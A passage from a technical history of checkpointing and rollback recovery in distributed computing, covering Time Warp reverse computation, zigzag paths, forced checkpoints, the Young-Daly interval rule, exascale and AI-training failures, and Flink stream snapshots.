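Their example is a network switch with a buffer for 100 packets. When a packet arrives and there is room, the program adds one to the queue length and to an entry in a table of delays. When the buffer is full, it adds one to a count of lost packets. The program records which of these happened in one bit, which is all it needs to undo the event by subtracting what it added. A full copy of the state would take 103 words of memory.

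In tests, reverse computation was up to six times as fast as saving states. It helps less with operations that destroy information. If an event sets a variable to 5, the program can't compute the old value and has to save it. Events with complicated logic may need so many bits to record the path taken that saving the state takes less memory.

Reverse computation also doesn't help after a crash in any obvious way. Barnes, Carothers and colleagues (2013) point out in *Warp Speed* that a machine can fail partway through an event, whereas reverse code works from one event boundary to another.

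### How fast it runs

Barnes and colleagues ran ROSS, a Time Warp simulator that uses reverse computation, on the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They used PHOLD, a standard benchmark in which every event schedules one new event, either for the same simulated process or for another chosen at random. In these runs, 10% of events went to another process. The model had about 251 million simulated processes, and every run completed the same 33 trillion events.

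| Processor cores | Share of executed events rolled back | Running time in seconds | Completed events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.8% | 6,378 | 5.2 billion |
| 131,072 | 1.8% | 1,323 | 24.9 billion |
| 786,432 | 4.5% | 175 | 189 billion |
| 1,966,080 | 7.0% | 65 | 504 billion |

The previous record, by Bauer, Carothers and Holder in 2009, was 12.26 billion events per second on 65,536 processors of an earlier Blue Gene machine. On Sequoia, running the same model on 60 times as many cores made it 97 times as fast. Barnes and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the processors' fast cache memory, which could hold more of the model as each core's share shrank.

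Rollbacks became more common as the work per core fell, but they did not cascade out of control as they had on the earlier machine. There, a cascade of rollbacks reduced the event rate at about 128,000 cores, with only eight simulated processes for each running copy of the simulator.

PHOLD is an easy test in some respects, because the load is even and an event does little more than generate random numbers. Ross, Li and colleagues (2018) caution that more complex and uneven models may not scale as well. But Barnes and colleagues cite a more realistic model, of a computer network with 50 million nodes, that processed more than a billion events per second on 16,384 cores with less than 1% of its events rolled back.

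Researchers are still reducing the overhead of rollback. Mazzucchi's method divides a process's memory into a grid of equal cells, and a few extra instructions mark a cell whenever the program writes to it. The next checkpoint copies only the marked cells. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't have to keep track of which blocks of memory the program has allocated. Tracking changes took at most half as much processor time as with an established method. Time Warp is still used for large models. *A large-scale distributed parallel discrete event simulation engines based on Warped2* (2025) extends an open-source Time Warp simulator for military wargames.

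### What makes cancellation safe

An anti-message works only if it can reach everything the original message affected. In a simulation, a message can change only the states of processes that the system can roll back, and the system delays any effect on the outside world until that effect is final. Jefferson's 2014 notes apply this rule strictly to shared files. If processes both read and write a file, the simulator must treat the file as another process, with its own clock and the ability to roll back. Otherwise, one process could read data that another wrote and then undid, and no anti-message would reach the process that read it.

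Program errors can also break this rule. A process working from wrong information may follow a bad pointer and overwrite the simulator's memory, which rollback cannot restore. Jefferson concludes in his notes that optimistic execution is safe only with a proof that an event cannot cause an undetected error from any state, including states that should never occur.

The system must also keep every message, and a state from which to redo the work, until global virtual time has passed that message's timestamp. If C had deleted its earlier states before B's anti-message arrived, it could have removed the plane due at 55 from its queue but not from its state.

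## 1988 to 1999: zigzag paths, useless checkpoints and forced checkpoints

Time Warp can safely delete old states because no rollback can go past global virtual time. Processes that save independently and keep no log have no such limit on rollback. The system has to decide which checkpoints are worth storing before a failure and, after one, work out from the messages which of them are consistent with each other. In the two-process example, P and Q saved eight checkpoints during the run and could use none of them when P failed. Between 1988 and 1999, researchers worked out exactly when a checkpoint is useless, and tried to prevent useless checkpoints by making processes take extra ones.

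### Finding the recovery line

Elnozahy and colleagues describe a method, dating back to Bhargava and Lian in 1988, for computing the recovery line. A checkpoint interval is the work a process does between two consecutive checkpoints. Every message carries the sender's identity and current interval number. The receiver records that its own current interval depends on the sender's interval, and saves this record with its next checkpoint.

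After a failure, the restarting process asks all the others for their notes. They stop work and reply, and the restarting process builds a rollback-dependency graph. The graph has a node for every checkpoint and a node for each process's live state, meaning its state when the failure occurred. Each node stands for the interval that ends there. An arrow runs from one node to another if

- the second is the next node of the same process, or
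- a process sent a message in the first interval and another process received it in the second.

An arrow means that undoing the first interval also undoes the second. The restarting process marks its lost live state, then marks every node it can reach by following arrows. The last unmarked nodes, one from each process, form the recovery line.

When P fails at minute 48, the marking follows this route:

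P at 48 → Q at 45 → P at 40 → Q at 35 → P at 30 → Q at 25 → P at 20 → Q at 15 → P at 10

Q's live state comes after its checkpoint at 45, so it is marked too, and only the two initial states remain unmarked. If Q fails instead, only Q's live state is marked, so P keeps working.

The same procedure works for an error discovered late. Wang (1993), in *Space Reclamation for Uncoordinated Checkpointing in Message-Passing Systems*, proposes excluding any checkpoint that may already contain the error. In this graph, that means marking those checkpoints at the start. For the misread currency, the supervisor would mark the pricing agent's 10:15 checkpoint, then follow the price message to the ordering agent's 10:30 checkpoint.

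Wang also points out that the graph sometimes has to include acknowledgements. Suppose P sends Q a message, receives Q's acknowledgement, deletes its copy of the message and saves a checkpoint. If Q then rolls back to a checkpoint from before the message arrived, the message is in transit, but P can no longer resend it. The acknowledgement is an orphan, so P has to roll back as well. A system that logs incoming messages before acknowledging them avoids these extra rollbacks.

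### Zigzag paths

Marking finds the recovery line for a particular failure, but it doesn't directly show whether a given checkpoint could ever belong to a consistent set. Two checkpoints can't belong to the same consistent set if one happened before the other in Lamport's sense. Two concurrent checkpoints can also be incompatible, because of a third process.

Suppose process B takes checkpoints at minutes 0 and 60. B sends C a message at 20, and C receives it before taking a checkpoint at 30. A also takes a checkpoint at 30, then sends B a message at 40. A's and C's checkpoints are concurrent, but a consistent set also needs one from B. B's checkpoint at 0 doesn't record sending the message that C has received, and B's checkpoint at 60 records receiving a message that A's checkpoint doesn't record sending. A checkpoint by B at minute 30 would have worked.

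Netzer and Xu (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Consistent Global Snapshots*, called this kind of connection a zigzag path. A zigzag path from checkpoint X to checkpoint Y is a series of messages in which

- X's process sends the first message after X,
- whichever process receives a message sends the next one, in the same checkpoint interval or a later one, and
- Y's process receives the last message before Y.

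In a causal chain, a process has to receive one message before it sends the next. On a zigzag path, it may send the next message first if both events fall in the same checkpoint interval. B sent its message to C 20 minutes before A sent its message to B, yet the two messages form a zigzag path from A's checkpoint to C's. Each of B's checkpoints records both the send to C and the receipt from A, or neither, so restoring B can't undo one without the other.

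Netzer and Xu proved that a set of checkpoints can be part of a consistent global checkpoint if and only if no zigzag path leads from any member of the set to itself or to another member. Here, live states count as checkpoints.

A zigzag path from X to Y rules the set out because no consistent global checkpoint can contain both. X doesn't record sending the first message, so its receiver must go back to a checkpoint from before that message arrived. The receiver sent the second message in the same interval or later, so that checkpoint doesn't record sending it either. The same reasoning applies to each later message on the path, so Y's process must go back to a checkpoint from before the last message arrived, but Y records receiving that message.

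The theorem also holds in the other direction. Each member of the set starts at its chosen checkpoint and every other process at its live state, and any process with an orphan message then rolls back. Each rollback traces back to a member through a series of messages that forms a zigzag path. If no such path leads to a member, no member has to roll back. The other processes roll back no further than their initial states, which record no received messages, so the rollbacks end and the result is consistent.

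It follows that a checkpoint is useless if and only if it lies on a zigzag cycle, a zigzag path from the checkpoint back to itself. Seven of the checkpoints in the two-process example do. Each cycle consists of two messages, listed here by the minute when they were sent:

| Checkpoint | First message, sent after it | Interval in which the other process receives it | Second message, sent in that same interval | Second message arrives |
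|---|---|---|---|---|
| P at 40 | 42 | Q, 35 to 45 | 37 | 38 |
| Q at 35 | 37 | P, 30 to 40 | 32 | 33 |
| P at 30 | 32 | Q, 25 to 35 | 27 | 28 |
| Q at 25 | 27 | P, 20 to 30 | 22 | 23 |
| P at 20 | 22 | Q, 15 to 25 | 17 | 18 |
| Q at 15 | 17 | P, 10 to 20 | 12 | 13 |
| P at 10 | 12 | Q, 0 to 15 | 7 | 8 |

The initial checkpoints are not on a cycle because no message arrived before them. Q's checkpoint at 45 is not on one because Q sent nothing after it. It is consistent with P's live state, so it helps if Q fails but not if P fails and loses that state.

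Elnozahy and colleagues add that the result applies to systems that use only checkpoints. If execution is piecewise deterministic, Q could restart from its checkpoint at 35 and use its log to rerun to minute 42, between the two messages that make P's checkpoint at 40 useless. Wang treats every state that a process can rebuild from its log as an additional, logical checkpoint.

### Which checkpoints a system can delete

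Under independent checkpointing, systems traditionally worked out the recovery line for a failure of every process at once and deleted all checkpoints before it. In the two-process example, that line is at minute 0, so P and Q could not delete any of their ten checkpoints, and the number would keep growing.

Wang found that a checkpoint can be useful in some future recovery if and only if it appears on at least one of a set of recovery lines, one for each process. Each line is computed as if its process had lost its live state. The computation leaves out messages that other processes have received since their latest checkpoints, because a later rollback could undo those receipts.

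At minute 48, before any failure, the recovery line for a failure of P consists of the two initial checkpoints, and the line for a failure of Q consists of Q's checkpoint at 45 and P's live state. P and Q therefore need to keep only these three checkpoints and can delete the seven on zigzag cycles. Wang proved that *N* processes never need to keep more than *N*(*N* + 1)/2 checkpoints in total, which is three for two processes.

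Wang simulated the method using recorded communication from four parallel programs whose processes took about ten checkpoints per run. The table shows how many checkpoints each method kept at the point where the two differed most.

| Program | Processors | Kept by the traditional method | Kept by Wang's method | Proven maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell placement (chip design) | 8 | 39 | 7 | 36 |
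| Channel router (chip design) | 8 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Knight's tour | 6 | 24 | 10 | 21 |
| N-queens | 6 | 41 | 5 | 21 |

The saving is only in storage. A failure still rolls the processes back just as far.

Deleting checkpoints that newer ones have replaced is risky when errors can go unnoticed, but a checkpoint on a zigzag cycle can always be deleted safely because no consistent global checkpoint contains it.

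A later rollback can't make such a checkpoint useful either. If Q rolls back far enough to undo the receipt at minute 43, it also undoes sending the message of minute 37, which P's checkpoint at minute 40 records as received. P then has to roll back past minute 40, which removes the checkpoint.

### Forced checkpoints

A system can prevent useless checkpoints instead of deleting them. In communication-induced checkpointing, processes can save checkpoints at any time, but each message carries extra information that the receiver uses to decide whether to save a forced checkpoint before processing the message. The processes exchange no separate coordination messages.

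One family of methods prevents dangerous patterns of messages and checkpoints. The simplest uses Russell's 1980 rule that within each checkpoint interval, a process must receive all its messages before it sends any. To enforce the rule, a process takes a checkpoint before receiving a message if it has sent one since its last checkpoint. Every zigzag path is then a causal chain, which can't lead from a checkpoint back to itself because an event can't happen before itself.

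In the two-process example, the rule forces P to save a checkpoint just before each of the messages that arrive at 18, 28 and 38, and Q just before each of those that arrive at 13, 23, 33 and 43. When P fails at 48, the recovery line consists of P's checkpoint at 40 and Q's checkpoint just before the message that arrives at 43. P loses eight minutes of work and Q loses five, whereas each would lose 48 without the rule. But the processes save 15 checkpoints besides their initial ones, instead of eight.

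Methods in the other family number the checkpoints. In the method that Briatico, Ciuffoletti and Simoncini published in 1984, each process keeps a counter that starts at 0 and increases by one at every voluntary checkpoint. Each message carries the sender's counter. If that value is higher than the receiver's counter, the receiver raises its counter to match and saves a forced checkpoint before processing the message. Checkpoints with the same number are consistent, because a process that receives a message sent after the sender's checkpoint *n* will have saved a checkpoint numbered *n* or higher before processing it.

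In the two-process example, this method forces the same seven checkpoints:

| Number | P saves at | Q saves at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 (forced) |
| 2 | 18 (forced) | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 (forced) |
| 4 | 28 (forced) | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 (forced) |
| 6 | 38 (forced) | 35 |
| 7 | 40 | 43 (forced) |
| 8 | none | 45 |

Many of these checkpoints are redundant. If only P saved voluntarily, at the same times as before, its messages would force Q to save at 13, 23, 33 and 43, and Q's messages would not force P to save. The recovery line after P's failure would be the same, with eight checkpoints instead of 15. Letting each process choose its own times makes the other process save more often.

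Wang's thesis presents a looser version, lazy checkpoint coordination, in which checkpoints with the same number have to form a consistent set only for every *Z*th number. With a larger *Z*, processes take fewer forced checkpoints but can roll back further after a failure.

Later methods put more information on each message so that the receiver can skip some forced checkpoints. *Evaluations of domino-free communication-induced checkpointing protocols* (Tsai, Wang and Kuo, 1999) showed by a counterexample that a method that forces a checkpoint only under narrower conditions does not always force fewer, contrary to what designers had assumed. Taking a checkpoint that seems unnecessary can remove the need for two later ones.

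They also proved that no method can be the best in every run. In their proof, a process must either save a checkpoint early or wait, without knowing how the run will continue. If the run continues in one way, waiting leads to two forced checkpoints where saving early would have needed only one. If the run stops before that, the early checkpoint was unnecessary. However, Tsai and colleagues proved that the common assumption holds within one family of numbering methods, so researchers can still rank the methods in that family.

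### Measurements of forced checkpoints

Researchers expected communication-induced checkpointing to let processes save their state when the overhead was lowest, and to scale well because it needed no global coordination. Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues knew of no published implementation, so they built one and tested both claims in *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (1999).

They compared three methods: the 1984 numbering method, a refined numbering method by Hélary, Mostefaoui, Netzer and Raynal, and a pattern method by Baldoni, Quaglia and Ciciani that saves whenever it suspects a zigzag cycle. They ran four NASA benchmark programs on four workstations. The programs represent typical calculations in fluid dynamics, and take 17 to 26 minutes each. Processes saved voluntarily at random intervals, averaging either six or eight minutes. With the six-minute average, each process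 took the following number of checkpoints:

| Program | Voluntary | Forced, 1984 numbering | Forced, refined numbering | Forced, pattern method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 6 | 15 | 14 | 63 |
| CG | 5 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| LU | 4 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| SP | 5 | 11 | 11 | 43 |

In all of these runs, and in those with the eight-minute average, processes took at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones. The refined numbering method, which adds more data to each message, performed only slightly better than the 1984 one. The pattern method performed worst because many of the cycles it tried to prevent would never have formed, and several processes often took checkpoints to break the same cycle.

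Alvisi and colleagues reported that running time increased by 5 to 40%, although the times they list imply 7 to 54%. Part of the slowdown came from processes saving checkpoints at different times. These programs exchange partial results in rounds, so when one process pauses to save, the others soon have to wait for its result.

To study larger systems, they built a simulator and checked it against the runs with four processes. As they increased the number of processes from 4 to 8 to 16, forced checkpoints per process grew almost in proportion. They tried one communication pattern in which processes sent about ten messages to random partners between voluntary checkpoints, and another in which they sent about 500 to two fixed neighbours. All the methods did better with light, random communication.

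This growth fits the upper limit on forced checkpoints in the 1984 method. Only voluntary checkpoints raise the highest counter in the system, and every checkpoint raises its own process's counter by at least one. If each of *n* processes takes *k* voluntary checkpoints, no counter can exceed *n* × *k*, so no process takes more than (*n* − 1) × *k* forced checkpoints. With four processes, the limit is three forced checkpoints for every voluntary one, and Alvisi and colleagues measured 2 to 2.5. With 16 processes, the limit is 15.

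The number of forced checkpoints also depends on the program, so an operator can't plan storage for a run as easily as with coordinated checkpoints. Voluntary checkpoints are also hard to schedule, because one taken just after a forced checkpoint protects little new work but still forces other processes to save. Alvisi and colleagues tried skipping a voluntary checkpoint if a forced one had occurred in the last 60 or 90 seconds. With the 90-second rule, the BT program under the 1984 method went from 6 voluntary and 15 forced checkpoints per process to 3 and 7. The ratio of forced to voluntary checkpoints fell below two to one only in LU, which took 4 voluntary and 6 forced checkpoints under the numbering methods with the 60-second rule.

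Writing checkpoints in the background caused another problem. Suppose P starts writing a checkpoint and sends Q a message that forces Q to take one too. If P fails before its own checkpoint is on disk, Q's forced checkpoint has no matching checkpoint at P and is useless. P could hold back its messages until the write finishes, but that slows the program. Alvisi and colleagues considered both options and accepted the risk because failures are rare.

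They stressed that their results apply only to the programs they studied, which communicate constantly and in regular patterns, the hardest case for these methods. They also found no points in those programs where saving a checkpoint would have had especially low overhead, so the freedom to choose when to save helped little. It might help more in a program whose state shrinks sharply at certain points or whose processes rarely communicate.

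## 1992 onwards: why large-scale computing chose coordinated checkpoints

With independent checkpoints, forced checkpoints and message logging, processes do not have to agree on when to save. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, designers in the 1980s wanted this because networks were slow, so the messages needed for coordination seemed to add a lot of overhead compared with a write to disk. Processors and networks then became much faster, while disk speeds barely improved. Researchers who measured working systems in the 1990s found that most of the overhead came from writing the processes' states to storage, regardless of the method used to decide when to write them.

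### Measuring the overhead

*Measured Performance of Consistent Checkpointing* gives results from 1992 for eight programs on 16 workstations, with a coordinated checkpoint every two minutes. Running time rose by less than 1% for six of the programs and by 5.8% in the worst case. Saving the processes' states added much more time than synchronising them.

Two techniques kept the overhead low. With copy-on-write, the system protects the program's memory from changes and writes it to disk while the program continues. If the program tries to change a page that isn't yet on disk, the system first copies that page to a buffer. Incremental checkpointing saves only the pages that have changed since the last checkpoint. Some later systems detected changes by comparing short signatures of memory blocks, but a changed block can have the same signature as before, and the new checkpoint then contains old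 data. Calculations suggested that this would almost never happen, but Elnozahy and colleagues cite an experiment in which the technique proved unsafe in practice.

The 1994 experiments by Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel, which found logging slower than coordinated checkpointing, also compared coordinated checkpoints directly with independent ones. The programs took 48 to 73 minutes. With a checkpoint every two minutes, running time increased as follows:

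| Program | Total state (MB) | Messages per second | Independent | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 9.5 | 49.5 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid calculation | 35.1 | 16.0 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Sparse linear equations | 31.6 | 88.5 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Travelling salesman problem | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Coordination added at most 0.4 percentage points of overhead, and at most 0.1 with ten minutes between checkpoints. It made Gaussian elimination faster, because that program's processes run closely in step. Most of the overhead from coordination came from 16 machines writing to two file servers at about the same time. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel expected more servers to help, but contention for shared storage became a much bigger problem on later machines.

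*The Performance of Independent Checkpointing in Distributed Systems* also found that checkpoints added very little overhead and logging added a lot, but it recommended independent checkpointing for long-running programs that exchange small streams of data. This is largely consistent with the 1994 study, in which logging did not slow the program that sent almost no messages. For such programs, the choice between coordinated and independent checkpointing depends on factors other than logging overhead.

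### Six families compared

Elnozahy and colleagues compare the main methods in a table that leaves out the overhead of normal running, because studies had found that this overhead depended more on storage speed, machine speed and the time between checkpoints than on the method.

| Method | Needs piecewise determinism? | Can the domino effect occur? | How far back a process may have to go | Releasing output |
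|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated checkpointing | no | yes | no limit | not possible |
| Coordinated checkpointing | no | no | last global checkpoint | very slow |
| Communication-induced checkpointing | no | no | possibly several checkpoints | very slow |
| Pessimistic logging | yes | no | last checkpoint | fastest |
| Optimistic logging | yes | no | possibly several checkpoints | slow |
| Causal logging | yes | no | last checkpoint | fast |

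Processes that save checkpoints independently can't guarantee that any particular state won't be rolled back, so they can't safely release output without coordinating. With logging, a process replays its log after returning to a checkpoint, so it loses less work than the table suggests.

Coordinated checkpointing performs poorly only in handling output. Elnozahy and colleagues concluded that it was better overall than independent checkpointing, whose small gain in speed did not justify the more complicated recovery and the risk of the domino effect.

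### How often to save

A program that saves more often spends more time writing checkpoints but has less work to repeat after a failure. Young proposed a simple compromise in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974).

Let *C* be the time it takes to write a checkpoint and *M* the mean time between failures. A program that saves after every *T* minutes of work adds *C*/*T* to its running time by writing. A failure happens on average about halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 minutes of work. With one failure every *M* minutes, repeated work adds *T*/(2*M*). The overhead, as a share of the useful work, is therefore roughly

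*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Multiplying the two terms always gives *C*/(2*M*), whatever the value of *T*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

*T* = √(2*CM*)

Suppose a checkpoint takes 5 minutes and the machine fails every 3 hours on average. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes. Writing checkpoints then adds about 12% to the running time, and redoing work lost to failures adds another 12%. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since 20 or 90 minutes would raise the total overhead only from 24% to 31%.

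Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule because Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, made it more accurate. Young's version assumes that failures are rare compared with checkpoints. Daly allowed for failures during a restart and for several failures in a row, and arrived at

*T* = √(2*CM*) × [1 + ⅓√(*C*/2*M*) + ⅑(*C*/2*M*)] − *C*

for any *C* below 2*M*. In the example, this gives 39 minutes. The running time it leads to is never more than 0.2% above the best possible. The time needed to restart doesn't appear in the formula, because it lengthens the run by the same factor whatever the interval. In Daly's simulations, Young's simpler model worked well with 24 hours between failures and broke down completely with 15 minutes between them.

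Daly's model also implies that, at the best interval and not counting restarts, the machine is doing useful work for a fraction 1 − *T*/*M* of the time, which is 78% in the example.

Both versions assume that failures arrive at random and at a constant average rate, but real failures tend to cluster. *FTHP-MPI* (2025), which compares checkpointing with running every process twice, therefore simulates clustered failures, although it still sets its checkpoint intervals by the rule. For one program, a 46-second checkpoint and 16,000 seconds between failures gave an interval of about 20 minutes.

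### The fear that failures would outrun checkpoints

Elnozahy and colleagues wrote in their survey that the exact timing of checkpoints rarely mattered in practice, but it came to matter as machines grew. In Young's model, the overhead at the best checkpoint interval is √(2*C*/*M*), where *C* is the time to write a checkpoint and *M* is the mean time between failures. This overhead tends to be higher on larger machines because they have more parts that can fail and more memory to save.

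In a 2007 talk, Geist, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warned that checkpointing "ceases to be viable" on large systems. The laboratory was planning a machine for 2009 that might fail 20 times as often as its existing one, and every failure would kill the program using the failed part. But he also reported that two existing machines were running for six or seven days between interruptions, when people had feared they would run for only minutes.

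In *Challenges in Fault-Tolerance for Peta-ExaScale systems and research opportunities*, Cappello cited Los Alamos records showing about one failure per 10,000 hours for each processor socket, with no improvement in ten years. At that rate, a machine with 10,000 sockets would fail about once an hour, which he thought could happen as early as 2013 to 2016. Under Daly's model, such a machine would spend only about 30% of its time on useful work if each checkpoint took 30 minutes.

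Some researchers proposed returning to message logging. In hybrid designs, processes coordinate their checkpoints within a group, and the system logs only the messages that cross between groups. A failure then rolls back one group instead of the whole machine. Others proposed replication, which runs two copies of every process side by side.

The way supercomputer programs work limits how much time logging can save. Most of them communicate through MPI, the standard library for parallel programs. As Sato (2014) describes it, standard MPI ends every process when one fails, and someone then has to replace the failed node, restart the program and restore the last checkpoint. Even with a library that let the other processes continue, those that exchange results at every step would soon have to wait for the restarted ones to catch up. Logging would save electricity because the surviving processes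 would not have to repeat work, but the program would finish only a little earlier.

Heavy communication also makes it hard to keep the overhead of logging low. In the 1994 tests, logging at the senders added 2.5% overhead to the sparse equation solver with a copy-on-write log and 26% without one.

Replication uses at least half the machine for duplicate work, so it is worthwhile only when checkpointing wastes more than that. In Daly's model, this happens when writing a checkpoint takes more than about a fifth of the mean time between failures. In the example of a 5-minute checkpoint and a 3-hour mean time between failures, the share is less than 3%.

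### What happened

Failures did become frequent, though later than Cappello had projected. Frontier, the exascale supercomputer at Oak Ridge, has over 60 million parts. In *Checkpointing Tips*, Atchley (2023) told Frontier's users to assume five hours between failures. On that basis, a program using the full machine should save a checkpoint about once an hour, and one using a fifth of it about every two hours.

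Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, estimated how much of Frontier's capacity this loses. They put the failure rate at one per 50,000 node-hours, where a node-hour is one of the machine's computers running for an hour. At that rate, Frontier's 9,408 nodes would have a failure every 5.3 hours on average. They applied the Young-Daly rule to the sizes and durations of 331,640 jobs from 2024.

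If every job took checkpoints at its best interval, 95.7% of the machine's time would go to useful computing, 2.8% to lost work, 1.2% to writing checkpoints and 0.3% to restarting. Without protective checkpoints, the useful share would be 91.4%. A job on 100 nodes runs for 500 hours on average before a failure, so it hardly needs checkpoints.

The largest jobs lose much more. Graziani and colleagues assume that every node saves 200 gigabytes and that all nodes share storage that accepts 6 terabytes a second. At that rate, a job on the full machine needs about 5 minutes to write a checkpoint and should save about once an hour. By Daly's model, it would lose about a sixth of its time, not counting restarts. These figures are modelled, and real jobs will have varied in memory use and failures. The analysis also leaves out failures that don't start in a single node, such as network congestion.

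Shared storage causes the problem that Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel saw with two file servers. If a job uses twice as many nodes, it has twice as much data to write while twice as many nodes wait, so each checkpoint takes four times as many node-hours. Graziani and colleagues therefore want future machines to save checkpoints to storage inside each node.

Copies inside a node are fast to save, but Atchley points out that they are inaccessible if the node crashes. Some systems combine several kinds of storage, saving checkpoints frequently nearby and occasionally in the shared file system. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) extends the Young-Daly rule to this case. If a level of storage protects against failures that occur at rate λ, and saving there takes time *C*, that level adds an overhead of about √(2λ*C*). The total overhead is the sum over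 the levels.

Writing checkpoints in the background also reduces the overhead. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a large system may take several minutes to save its state but stop the program for only a few seconds. If only 10 seconds of the 5-minute checkpoint in the example stopped the program, the best interval would fall from 42 minutes to about 8, and Young's overhead from 24% to about 4%. A checkpoint can't be used until it is fully written, so each failure would also destroy about 5 extra minutes of work, adding nearly 3 percentage points.

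### Training large AI models

Training a large AI model makes similar demands on a machine. Many processors hold copies or parts of the same model. In each step, they use different batches of data to calculate adjustments to the model's parameters, then combine their results before starting the next step. *Aurora* (2025) reports that the failure rates of Aurora, the exascale supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, are in line with those of recent large AI training systems. According to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026), a single fault can end the whole job in that machine's linear algebra benchmarks. In AI training, too, the processors depend on one another too closely for the rest to continue when one fails.

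Some newer methods avoid restarting every machine from a checkpoint in shared storage. In *PHOENIX* (2026), a spare node replaces the failed one, and the system restores the model's parameters and optimizer state (the running totals used to adjust the parameters) on the spare. All the nodes then discard their work from the interrupted step and resume from the last completed one. In comparisons on two supercomputers, training consistently took less time with this method than with ordinary checkpoints. The comparisons used a model of failures, so they don't show how the method handles the messier failures of a long production run.

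The nodes still roll back together, but by less than one step. When a step ends, they have exchanged all its results and have not yet sent any for the next. Their states at that point form a consistent global state with no messages in transit, so no rollback needs to go back past that point.

Graziani and colleagues note that a training run can sometimes continue after a node fails without returning to a checkpoint, because it may lose only an unimportant part of one batch's results. A climate simulation can't continue without the part of the world that the lost node was simulating, so it has to return to a checkpoint.

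Coordinated checkpointing suits supercomputing and AI training largely because one operator controls the whole job. The operator can stop every process, save them all at the same step and restore them all without outside cooperation. The processes already wait for each other as they work, so pausing them together adds little delay, and letting some run ahead would gain little.

Delayed output also does little harm, since the results are mostly files that people read later. If a training run rolls back an hour, the operator has to repeat an hour of computing, but nobody has yet shipped goods or paid an invoice based on the lost work.

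## 2015 onwards: snapshots in stream processing and exactly-once results

A stream-processing system runs programs whose input, such as card payments or clicks, never stops arriving. It divides the work among many processes, which pass records to one another and maintain running results, such as a count of each customer's orders.

A supercomputer job can save all its processes at the end of a step, but a continuous stream has no steps. Some earlier systems created them. Naiad halted all its processes for each snapshot, and Spark Streaming cut the input into small batches, which delayed results. In *Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows*, Carbone, Fóra and colleagues (2015) adapted Chandy and Lamport's markers to avoid both halting and batching. They built their method into Apache Flink, an open-source stream processor.

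### Barriers and alignment

The method requires channels that deliver records in order. It also requires the system to be able to read its input again, so the input usually sits in a durable log such as Apache Kafka, which stores records in numbered order. In a graph of processes without loops, a snapshot works as follows:

1. A coordinator tells the source processes, which read the input, to start a snapshot. Each source saves its position in the log, sends a marker called a barrier along all its outgoing channels, and continues reading.
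2. When a barrier reaches a process on one input, the process stops reading that input and lets its records collect in a buffer. It keeps reading the inputs whose barriers have not arrived. Flink calls this wait alignment.
3. When barriers have arrived on all inputs, the process saves its state, sends the barrier onwards and reopens its inputs.
4. When every process has confirmed that its state is in durable storage, the snapshot is complete and the system can restart from it.

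*State Management in Apache Flink* (Carbone, Ewen and colleagues, 2017) describes how a process can keep running while it writes its state. If the state is in an embedded database, the process marks the current version, and a background thread writes that version out while new updates go elsewhere. If the state is in memory, the process uses copy-on-write.

### Counting each order once

Suppose a shop takes orders through a website and an app and keeps a log for each. One source reads the website's orders (w1, w2 and so on), another reads the app's (a1, a2 and so on), and both send them to a process that counts all orders. The website source sends its barrier after w2, and the app source sends its own after a3. The app's channel is slower.

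| What reaches the counter | What the counter does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| w1, a1, w2 | Counts them | 3 |
| Barrier from the website | Stops reading the website's channel | 3 |
| w3 | Leaves it in the buffer | 3 |
| a2, a3 | Counts them | 5 |
| Barrier from the app | Saves the count of 5 and reopens the website's channel | 5 |
| w3 from the buffer, then a4 | Counts them | 7 |

The counter now crashes. The snapshot contains a count of 5, position 2 in the website's log and position 3 in the app's. After the restart, the sources read again from w3 and a4, and the count returns to 7. The counter has processed w3 and a4 twice, but the crash erased the effect of the first pass. Engineers call this exactly-once processing, meaning that each record affects the saved state once, however often a process handles it.

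The snapshot doesn't need to include channel contents, because the counter has already counted every record sent before the barriers, and the sources will resend every later record after a rollback.

Flink also lets users turn alignment off. The counter would then count w3 as soon as it arrived and save a count of 6. After the crash, the website source would send w3 again, and the final count would be 8. Here w3 is an orphan message. Flink calls this weaker guarantee at-least-once.

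Under Chandy and Lamport's rules, the counter would save its state at the first barrier, when the count was 3, and then record a2 and a3 as the contents of the app's channel. After a restart, it would count those two first and reach 5, so both snapshots are correct. Alignment makes the snapshot smaller but delays w3.

Loops need extra work because a process in a loop would wait forever for a barrier that must first pass through the process itself. In Carbone and colleagues' algorithm, such a process waits only for the barriers on its other inputs, then copies its state, sends the barrier on, and logs every record that arrives through the loop until the barrier returns. The snapshot includes this log, so the only in-transit records it contains are those inside loops.

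In the 2015 tests on ten machines, halting all processes for each snapshot stopped work for one to two seconds at a time, and barriers slowed the program much less. King, a mobile games company, later ran Flink with 100 to 500 gigabytes of state, and Carbone and colleagues measured an average alignment delay there of 1.3 seconds per snapshot, regardless of state size. The delay grew with the number of parallel processes and the number of times the program redistributed records among them.

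### When a channel is slow

Barriers travel in line with the records and move no faster. When one process can't keep up, buffers fill and the processes that feed it have to slow down, which is called backpressure. Heise and Ewen (2020), in *From Aligned to Unaligned Checkpoints*, report that alignment takes milliseconds in a healthy program but can take much longer under backpressure. It can take hours when a path is very slow, according to Apache Flink's *Stateful Stream Processing*.

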